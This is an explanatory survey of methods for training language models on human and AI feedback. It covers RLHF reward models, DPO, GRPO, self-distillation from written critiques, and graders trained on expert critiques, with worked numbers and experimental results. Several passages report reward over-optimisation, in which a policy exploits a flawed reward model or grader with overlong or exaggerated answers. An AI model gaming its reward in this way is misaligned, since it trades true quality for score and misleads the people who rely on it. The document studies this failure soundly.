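# Training language models on critiques, multi-criteria ratings and feedback from non-experts

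## The standard method and the assumptions it makes about feedback

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At that stage, it may continue a question instead of answering it. People, or other models in their place, then judge the model's answers, and the developers use those judgments to make good answers more likely. The best-known way to train on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, an annotator (a person who gives feedback for training or evaluation) usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

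Annotators could give developers more information by writing down what is wrong with an answer, marking the sentence that contains the mistake, or scoring accuracy and tone separately. They also differ in how careful they are and what they value, and on a hard question they may be unable to tell which answer is right. Most research on these cases changes one part of the standard method.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to 2017 work in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the three-stage recipe that ChatGPT followed. Leading models no longer use that recipe in its pure form. Lambert describes those of 2026 as products of many rounds of training that combine RLHF with imitation of example answers and reinforcement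 learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. He says RLHF now mainly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and annotators can easily disagree about both.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method starts with a model that developers have already trained to answer questions by imitating example answers. This model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Sampling from it twice usually gives two different answers. An annotator picks one, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

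For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected their judgments on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once. The team then broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

Training needs a score for answers that nobody has compared. The developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. This number is the scalar reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects it to the annotators' choices:

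P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 2 and the other a 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73% of judgments will favour the first answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1 because the formula uses only the difference. A reward therefore has no meaning on its own.

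The developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. The second choice contradicts the current rewards, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those rewards is about 2.7 times as large as for the first.

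### Training the policy under a penalty

In the last stage the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the policy itself produces, so it grows large when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever write. The number β sets the price of moving away.

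The best policy under this objective, π*(y|x), is exactly proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces the two answers with rewards 2 and 1 equally often. At β = 1, the best policy produces them in the ratio 73 to 27, the same split as among the annotators. The ratio is 88 to 12 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a stand-in for true quality. It learned from answers that the starting policy produced, and it is reliable only for answers roughly like those. Liu and colleagues describe a gap between the learned reward and an unobserved true utility. They explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the stored comparisons, while optimisation favours answers that the model greatly overrates. The policy also changes as it trains and begins to write things that were rare or absent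 in the data. Past some point the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or, by many authors, reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers as symptoms. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, cite evidence that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more.

Early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage, an algorithm that limits the size of each update and needs an extra network to predict the expected reward. Two later methods are simpler.

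Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward r, then substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference model and the stored comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently orders the pair wrongly.

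Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, drops PPO's extra network. Instead, it samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group succeed or all fail, every score is zero, so the prompt affects the policy only through the penalty.

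DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry formula and all its assumptions. GRPO accepts any scalar reward, whether from a reward model, a software test or a rubric (a written list of criteria with points), so the assumptions about feedback depend on how the reward is produced.

### What the method takes for granted

The penalty limits the harm from a reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data. It helps little when the comparisons are misleading, because a reward model that fits them well will reproduce their faults. The standard method works as intended only if the feedback satisfies several assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of them and adds that they often fail in practice.

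Each judgment carries at most one bit of information, because the annotator only picks one of two answers. The choice is recorded the same way whether the rejected answer misplaced a comma or recommended a lethal dose of a drug. The reward model can infer the reason only from patterns across many pairs, and if the friendly answers in the data also tend to be long, those patterns may not show whether annotators preferred friendliness or length.

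The formula also assumes that quality has a single dimension. If each answer has one score, preferences cannot form a cycle, but people's preferences sometimes do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, people may prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the scalar reward's inability to represent such cycles as the motive for methods that drop it and treat training as a game between policies.

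The Bradley-Terry model in its usual form assumes one reward function for everybody and treats departures from it as noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that pooled comparisons reflect an aggregation rule that nobody explicitly chose, rather than a neutral human preference. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones. The fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes detailed answers more than 98% of the time, even though 40% of annotators prefer brief ones.

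Finally, the usual loss gives every annotator's choice the same weight, as though all annotators were equally careful and able to judge the task. Statisticians can add a reliability parameter for each annotator, but the standard method has none. No reweighting corrects the data when most annotators are wrong. If people pick the correct answer on some kind of question only 40% of the time, the fitted reward for the correct answer minus that for the incorrect one is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and more comparisons from the same people only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

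InstructGPT offers some reassurance that real data do not violate these assumptions badly. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other contractors' choices with 69.6%. But the contractors had passed a screening test for, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and they were judging prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in preference. Two annotators who each independently pick the better answer 84% of the time will agree on about 73% of pairs. So will two people drawn from a population in which 84% always prefer one answer, 16% always prefer the other, and nobody makes mistakes.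 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a formal result that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed, and annotators must rank three or more answers.

### One answer, four kinds of feedback

An invented example shows how information is lost. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen he may take for a sore back. Answer A is friendly and gives the usual dose correctly, but it is 600 words long and wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. Answer B is curt, but in 60 words it gives the same dose and warns him about the bleeding. A pharmacist reviews answer A.

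| Form of feedback | What the pharmacist hands over | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "B is better than A." | Whether the reason was the warning, the length or the tone, and how much it mattered |
| Critique | "The dose is right, but ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Warn him first, and cut the rest." | How to turn the words into a change in the policy |
| Marked passage | A mark on the sentence "Ibuprofen is fine to take with warfarin", with the label "false" | What the sentence should have been, and what to do about faults that sit in no single sentence, such as length |
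| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Tone 5, dose 5, interaction 1, brevity 2 | How much each criterion should count |

The ratings can also mislead, because their plain average is 3.25, a middling score for an answer that could put the man in hospital. Someone has to decide that the interaction matters more than the tone, and when criteria conflict, that decision shapes the policy.

OpenAI's contractors recorded some of this richer information in 2022. For the evaluation, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 overall and filled in eleven yes-or-no labels, including whether it contained made-up information or harmful advice. The reward model's loss used only the rankings.

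### Non-experts and simulated annotators

Suppose the patient chooses between the answers instead of the pharmacist. He can tell that A is kinder and B is quicker to read, and nobody can judge those qualities better than he can. But he cannot tell which answer is right about warfarin, and he may well pick A. He is a non-expert on the drug interaction, meaning a person who cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones on a given task in the time available. Whether someone is a non-expert therefore depends on the task as well as the person. The pharmacist becomes a non-expert when the next prompt asks for a proof in topology, and she may be one on drug interactions too if she has thirty seconds and no reference book. Ji and colleagues note that weaknesses of human feedback, such as inconsistency and bias, become more pronounced on complex tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

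It is difficult to test how a method handles bad feedback using real people. Human data is expensive, and Lambert writes that open research groups could not afford budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million for it in the years after ChatGPT. The researcher also needs to know which feedback was bad, and with people this is often uncertain. Many experiments therefore use simulated annotators, which are language models that stand in for the people giving feedback. The researcher can start with questions that have known answers, introduce errors by reversing 20% of the choices at random or instructing the model to favour long answers, and then test every method on the same judgments.

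Commercial training uses a related substitution, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to save money. Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that a model prefers it. This leaves open how closely the two probabilities match and how a mismatch affects the policy. They report that AI feedback can equal human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. However, most readers can judge a summary or a chat, so these results are weak evidence about tasks that the annotators cannot check.

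Simulating non-experts has further weaknesses. A model instructed to play a layperson may still have knowledge of warfarin that influences its choices. If the simulated annotator and the LLM judge (a language model that scores the results) have similar preferences, a method can score well by satisfying preferences that no human shares. The simulation also includes only the errors that the researcher thought to build in. Testing a method with 20% random reversals doesn't show how it handles an error that many patients share because they all believe the same confident sentence about ibuprofen.

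## Training a model directly on written critiques

The developers learn much more from the pharmacist's critique of answer A than from her preference for B. The argument for training on critiques starts from this difference, but it holds only if a comparison contains little information, a critique contains more, and the extra information bears on what a better answer would look like. The model must also be able to use that information, and the benefit must outweigh the harm from errors introduced by the critiques and the training method.

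A comparison carries one full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. When 73% of judgments favour the first answer, each judgment carries about 0.84 bits. Annotators' mistakes also reduce the information. If both answers are equally likely to be better and the annotator picks correctly 84% of the time, each choice gives only about 0.37 bits about which is better. A pass-or-fail reward also carries at most one bit. On a problem that the model solves once in twenty attempts, each result carries about 0.29 bits.

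It is harder to show that a critique carries more *relevant* information. A 30-word critique takes more bits to store, but most of them encode the choice of words, and a critic who writes "this could be clearer" under every answer supplies nothing useful. One way to measure the useful information is to train once with the critique and once with something less informative, such as "your answer was wrong", and compare the results. An annotator may get through several comparisons in the time it takes to write one critique, so a fair test would allow the same annotation time for both kinds of feedback. The 2026 experiments described below do not test this, because their feedback comes from programs and language models.

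### Imitating revised answers

The early methods turned critiques into ordinary training examples. In imitation learning from language feedback, which dates from 2022 and 2023, a person writes a critique of the model's answer. The model then receives the prompt, its answer and the critique, and writes several revisions. A second model picks the revision that best follows the critique. The developers fine-tune the first model to give that revision in response to the original prompt alone, so it must learn to write the improved answer without a critique. They can then repeat the cycle with new answers.

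Researchers tried the method on summaries and code. A single round did worse than drawing 64 answers from the model and using a reward model to pick the best. The method also needs new human effort for every answer it improves, whereas a trained reward model can score new answers without any.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats whether to keep or drop the critique during training as a central choice. A 2024 method called ALT (alignment with textual feedback) keeps it. The model writes an answer, receives written feedback, and is trained to predict that answer from the prompt and the feedback together. Bad answers are useful because they teach the model which kinds of text draw which complaints. Developers then steer the model by adding to the prompt the feedback they want its answer to receive. ALT beat PPO at reducing toxic text and matched it on summarisation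 with 20% of the samples. However, it does not identify which words in a bad answer prompted the complaint.

### Carrying a revision back to the first attempt

Most users want a good answer on the first try, before any critique exists. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that reinforcement learning does not automatically carry the benefit of a critique back to that first try. In their setting, a model answers a prompt x₀ with a first answer y₀. A critic comments on y₀, and the prompt, answer and comment together form a longer prompt x₁, to which the model replies with a revision y₁. Ordinary multi-turn training rewards both answers. It makes good revisions more probable given x₁, but a user supplies only x₀. The same weights produce both answers, so the model's answers to x₀ could in principle improve as well,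 but the objective does not require it.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to write the critiques. The table gives scores for first attempts, which the model makes without any critique. In Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle where some characters always lie, ordinary multi-turn training led to slightly lower first-attempt accuracy than training without critiques. The Binary Matrix puzzle was an exception. First-attempt accuracy there rose from 12.5% to 95.0% under multi-turn training alone, so the skill sometimes carries over to attempts made without critiques.

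| Task | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, critique and revision | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench stories, scored 1 to 10 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

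The last two columns show the methods that Song and colleagues proposed. The first is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without feedback as it would after seeing feedback. The model writes a revision, y₁, with the critique in its prompt, and the update then changes the probability of that revision given x₀ alone. The size and direction of the update depend on an advantage, A = R(y₁) − b, where R is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a baseline.

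GRPO would use the mean reward of the revisions as the baseline b. Suppose the model writes N revisions and each succeeds with probability p. The probability that all of them receive the same reward, which makes every advantage zero, is p^N + (1 − p)^N. With 8 revisions and a success rate of 95%, this happens in about 66% of groups. The model therefore learns less from critiques when they work well. Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts. If one first attempt in eight was right, a correct revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and a wrong one gets −0.125. The advantage of a correct revision shrinks only as more first attempts become correct.

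A second choice is how to handle the mismatch between the two prompts, since the revisions come from π(·|x₁) but the update changes π(·|x₀). An exact correction multiplies each update by π(y₁|x₀)/π(y₁|x₁), which is a product over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the revision. If each of 300 tokens is 2% less probable without the critique, the product is about 0.002. If each is 2% more probable, it is about 380. A few revisions would then dominate training. Song and colleagues drop the correction and accept a biased update, which in their tests was more stable and reached higher final accuracy than the versions that kept the correction. They also did worse with b set to zero, where wrong revisions have no effect and the model imitates only the correct ones, much as in the early methods.

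Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. After each attempt, it adds a loss, −log p(critique | prompt, answer), to the usual reinforcement learning, without showing the model a corrected answer. This is meant to help because a failed attempt, which contributes little to reward-only training, now provides a target for every token of the critique. If the model succeeds with probability ε, estimating even one component of the reward gradient reliably can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. On Binary Matrix, the untrained model succeeded about once in a thousand tries. The supporting theory assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, so it explains early training at best. A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers when it has no outside critique, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

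To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so a second try and a correctness signal do not explain the whole gain. But the critic was about 30 times as large as the learner and could presumably solve many of the problems itself, so the critiques may have helped partly by passing on the larger model's knowledge.

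*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using models that act step by step in an environment. It compares training on the correct action at each step where the model made a mistake with training to predict a critique of the mistake, without showing the correct action for that step. Training on critiques gave better results in every pairing of model and environment. A model can therefore learn something from a critique that it would not learn from the correct action alone, at least when a capable model writes the critique.

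The gains in mathematics were modest. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, self-distillation raised the score from 5.8% to 8.8%, or about one more problem, after training on one dataset, and from 4.2% to 5.8% after training on another.

### A separate signal for every token

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) trains a model on feedback without needing a revised answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) collect feedback on the model's answer, add it to the prompt, and compute how probable each token of the original answer is under the new prompt. They call the model without the feedback the student and the same model with the feedback the self-teacher.

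At one position in the answer, let p(v) be the student's probability for the next token v and q(v) the self-teacher's. SDPO minimises the divergence between them:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

summed over all positions. Training treats q as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. With the preceding text also fixed, the gradient is

Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)) · ∇log p(v)

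because the only other term is the gradient of the total probability, which always equals 1. Training moves against this gradient, so it acts like ordinary reinforcement learning with the advantage

A(v) = log(q(v) / p(v))

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The user replies, "Don't include n." If the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.15 after it, that token's advantage is ln(0.15/0.6), about −1.39, and training makes the plus sign less likely. A closing bracket whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 gets an advantage of about +0.98. Tokens whose probability stays the same get zero. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage, including the tokens that were right.

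The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Feedback consisted of messages such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the failure. If the model had solved the problem in another attempt, the self-teacher's prompt contained that solution instead. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for a well-tuned GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Both accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the feedback came from a random half of the tests used to score the final programs.

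The model's own correct solutions contributed to this result along with the error messages. In a shorter run, SDPO reached 39.9% with program output as the only feedback, 42.6% with the correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding program output to the solutions helped a good deal, but on most of the problems where SDPO beat GRPO, the model may have needed a correct solution as well as a description of what failed. SDPO still beat GRPO when the token advantages were averaged into one number per answer, which suggests that the content of the feedback helped independently of the finer credit for each token.

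Results on nine very hard problems are better evidence that a model can learn from error messages alone. On these problems, 64 attempts by the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of containing a solution. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time, using error messages to give it direction before its first success, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, against 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. It also solved one problem that neither alternative solved. The self-teacher could almost never solve these problems itself, so the token-level signal was useful even when the model could not yet write a correct revision.

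How well a model can use feedback depends on its size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew from slight at 0.6 billion parameters to substantial at 8 billion. SDPO did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this pattern to larger models being better at learning from material in the prompt. When the self-teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the teacher gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly toward the student gave about 50%.

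SDPO also worked in science and tool use without any written feedback, by showing the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and about 57% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO scored higher for both models tested. These results support self-distillation as a training method but provide little evidence about critiques.

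No person wrote feedback in any of these experiments. Researchers have since applied the idea to users' replies in ordinary conversations, where the feedback is vaguer and nobody has checked it.

### Pooling the critiques of several attempts

The failed answers in a GRPO group may have different faults. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put all the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and ask the model for revisions. If the group's average reward is low, they replace one failed answer with a successful revision. In a group of eight failures, this raises the mean reward from 0 to 0.125. The revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125, so the model can learn from the group again. The model also practises revising, so its revisions should improve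 as training continues.

They tested the method, called GOLF, on open-ended chat and writing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 50.19 across six measures with GOLF and 40.92 with Critique-GRPO, a method that uses each critique separately. Almost half of that gap comes from one measure, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.26 with GOLF and 66.96 with Critique-GRPO.

The baseline Pairwise-GRPO used the same kind of comparison reward as Critique-GRPO but no critiques. It scored 39.94 on the Llama model and 66.97 on the Qwen model, so adding individual critiques gained about one point on Llama and nothing on Qwen. On open-ended tasks, GOLF's benefit seems to come from combining critiques with several different attempts, or from how it uses the revisions. Qwen3-235B was again the critic and also assigned the reward. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and whether people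 would prefer them has not been tested.

### Why a solution can teach less than a critique

A complete reference solution contains everything needed to find an error. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes it at least as useful to a self-teacher as a critique. They marked the sentences where models went wrong in logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then measured how much the self-teacher's predictions shifted just after the first error, compared with the shift in correct passages of the same answer.

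With the reference solution in the prompt, the average shift at the error differed from the shift elsewhere by between −0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, depending on the model and task. With a critique by GPT-5.2, the difference was between 0.63 and 1.20. The critic had seen only the problem, the answer and the same reference solution, so the critique added no outside facts about the problem. The paper's explanation is that finding an error requires comparing the two derivations to find where they diverge. A model does this when it writes a critique, but not when it merely assigns probabilities to existing text.

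They also separated the critique into a quotation of the faulty sentence and an explanation of the fault. The quotation mostly determined where the shift occurred. The explanation mattered more for lowering the probability of the wrong continuation, and a larger teacher given only the quotation sometimes shifted probability the wrong way. Only marking an error may therefore be much less useful for this kind of training than marking it and explaining why it is wrong.

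Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found a similar ordering in full training runs on mathematics. A critique that followed the model's own steps led to 35.83% average accuracy, compared with 30.56% for a reference solution and 19.72% for GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems, and they reported each method's best checkpoint on those same problems. Their critic also saw the reference solution and copied out the correct steps before rewriting the faulty ones, so its output was close to a corrected solution in the model's own style.

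When the critic wrote only "this step is correct" instead of copying the step out, the self-teacher made many of the step's tokens less probable, apparently because the step's text no longer appeared in its prompt. A human critic would rarely copy out everything that was right. If the pharmacist writes only that the dose is correct, a similar method might make the model less likely to write the sentence she approved. Maniparambil and colleagues avoid much of this risk in training by applying the critique only to the sentence it quotes and the 50 tokens that follow.

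That version raised accuracy on logic puzzles larger than those in training by 5.5 points over GRPO's 50.9%. Reference-based self-distillation reached 56.7%, and adding critiques raised that to 60.6%. These runs used 320 puzzles and lasted 100 steps, so they show that the signal can train a small model but provide little evidence about commercial-scale training.

### Failed and partial replications

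*I-SDPO* (2026) reports a rerun of SDPO on science questions with Qwen3-8B, in which SDPO beat GRPO by about 9 points. Hübotter and colleagues' figures for the same model give a lead of roughly 2 points over four sciences. GRPO scored about 57% in the rerun and 71% in the original, so the size of SDPO's lead seems to depend heavily on how well GRPO is set up. I-SDPO scored 4.57 points higher than SDPO. It uses self-distillation mainly while all attempts at a question fail and turns to the reward once some succeed, on the grounds that the teacher's bias then hinders learning.

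*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) applies GRPO to correct attempts and SDPO to incorrect ones. In the I-SDPO rerun, this beat SDPO alone by only about a quarter of a point.

For some tasks, the text of the feedback did not help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used SDPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. The model reached 26.3% accuracy when self-distillation included results from running the code, and 30.4% when it did not. Scores varied widely between the three runs, but the version with feedback scored lower in each. One suggested explanation is that error messages give a model this large no new information. That would limit the earlier finding that larger models gain more from SDPO, although the task and the form of the feedback also differed.

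Error messages may also be too far removed from their causes. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), self-distillation deteriorated when successes were rare and the teacher had only raw feedback from the environment. Asking the model to first explain which decision caused the failure recovered much of the lost performance. This fits Maniparambil and colleagues' result, where the model also had to write out a diagnosis before the scoring became useful.

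Feedback that helps a model when included in its prompt does not always lead to improvement when the model is trained to do without it. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The feedback was a successful attempt rather than a critique. The model searched better with this attempt in its prompt, but training it to search as well without the attempt produced no lasting improvement. The model drifted towards stock phrases and searches that had little to do with the question. Training eventually helped, after an initial decline, when the teacher (the copy of the model that saw the successful attempt) changed slowly.

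Self-distillation can also make a reasoning model less likely to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that", even when it needs to check. This is because the student learns from a model that has the solution in its prompt and so has little need for such phrases. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that this loss of expressed uncertainty can harm both reasoning and reliability. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which two models were fine-tuned on their own correct reasoning with such expressions suppressed. Their AIME24 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, but these drops are only two and four problems out of 30, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in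 On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the damage occurs in the passages where the student was most uncertain.

Hübotter and colleagues saw the same change as a benefit. SDPO's answers averaged less than a third of the length of GRPO's, with fewer repetitions of "Hmm" and "Wait" and higher accuracy. Both accounts can be right, because only some expressions of doubt lead to a correction. Critiques may preserve more of the useful ones. On Knights and Knaves, when the teacher was given a critique, its top choice was a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of the tokens examined after errors, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. When it was given a reference solution, both figures were 4.9%.

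### When the critique is wrong

Suppose the patient on warfarin reviews answer B and writes, "Drop the bleeding warning, ibuprofen is harmless." Imitation learning from language feedback would favour the revision that drops the warning, because it selects revisions by how well they follow the critique. SDPO doesn't guard against bad critiques either. If the critique lowers the probability of the word "bleeding" from 0.6 to 0.15, the advantage is −1.39, the same as for a justified correction. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

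Song and colleagues' self-distillation offers more protection, because a separate reward scores the revision. If that reward is accurate, the dangerous revision gets 0 and its advantage cannot be positive. The protection disappears if the patient, or a judge with the same false belief, also supplies the reward. GOLF also accepts only revisions that score well, but in its chat experiments the same model wrote the critiques and gave the scores. Training a model to predict critiques has a different weakness, because the patient's false claim becomes the target text.

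Weak critiques did surprisingly little harm in Maniparambil and colleagues' training runs. When the model criticised its own wrong answers, accuracy reached 59.3%, close to the 60.6% achieved with a stronger critic. Their smallest critic, which they used only for measurements, once listed five "errors" in a logic puzzle and then called them all correct. But every critic had the reference solution, and the training method acted only on answers that a program had already marked wrong. The result shows some tolerance for vague or misplaced criticism, but the experiment did not test what happens when a critic confidently attacks a correct answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models which learn to follow critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

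*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) discards bad critiques. The model revises its answer in response to each critique, and the critique stays in the training data only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check against a rubric. The rubric check removes critiques that preceded a good revision but didn't cause it. A program can often check whether a revision is correct in mathematics, but checking an answer to the warfarin question would require someone who, unlike the patient, knows the right answer.

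## Using written critiques to train the grader

Most of the methods above use each critique to improve the answer it comments on. The pharmacist's critique of answer A could instead teach a grader, the model that scores answers during training, to look for drug interactions. The grader could then score thousands of answers that the pharmacist never reads.

Such a grader only approximates the pharmacist's judgement, so the policy can over-optimise it. One remedy is to train in rounds. Experts criticise a first batch of answers, and the developers teach a cheap grader to judge as the experts do. The policy trains against this grader until the experts, checking samples, find that quality has begun to fall. They then criticise new answers, which contain whatever tricks the policy has learned for exploiting the grader. The developers update the grader and resume training.

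### Short stories and research plans

In May 2026, researchers tested this procedure on two tasks whose outputs no program can check, using language models as the experts. In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. The judge's prompt gave it specific tastes, including requiring logical coherence and disliking clichés and explicit philosophical musing. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a short proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment that would take one researcher about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. Both experts wrote a detailed critique, then gave a score from 0 to 100.

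The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (S − S₀) / (S* − S₀)

Each S is the expert's average score for a policy's answers. S₀ is for the policy before training, S is for the policy trained against the cheap grader, and S* is for a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. If these are 40, 64 and 70, training against the cheap grader has recovered 24 of the 30 points between S₀ and S*, or 80% of the gap.

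Training directly on the expert's scores requires a lot of grading. On the story task, each training step used eight answers to each of eight prompts, so the expert would have to grade 64 stories per step, or 32,000 over 500 steps. The fine-tuned grader that required the fewest expert gradings needed 3,000 at the start and 1,500 for each further round of 500 steps.

### Prompting or fine-tuning the grader

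To guide the weak grader without changing its weights, the researchers either gave it a rubric or put examples of the expert's grading in its prompt. A model wrote the rubric after comparing the weak grader's judgments with the expert's. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the grader to reproduce the expert's critique, its reasoning about the score and the score itself.

| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
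|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Up to 35% of the gap, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

On plans, the prompted graders recovered 35%, less than the 39% the weak grader recovered with its original prompt and no expert samples, so adding rubrics and examples didn't help. The researchers suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to score. Only fine-tuning clearly worked on both tasks.

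But fine-tuning needs a lot of data before it helps. On stories, a grader fine-tuned on a small number of samples agreed with the expert less than it had before, and reversing this took thousands of samples. At ten minutes per critique, a novelist would need 500 hours to write the 3,000 critiques in the smallest starting batch.

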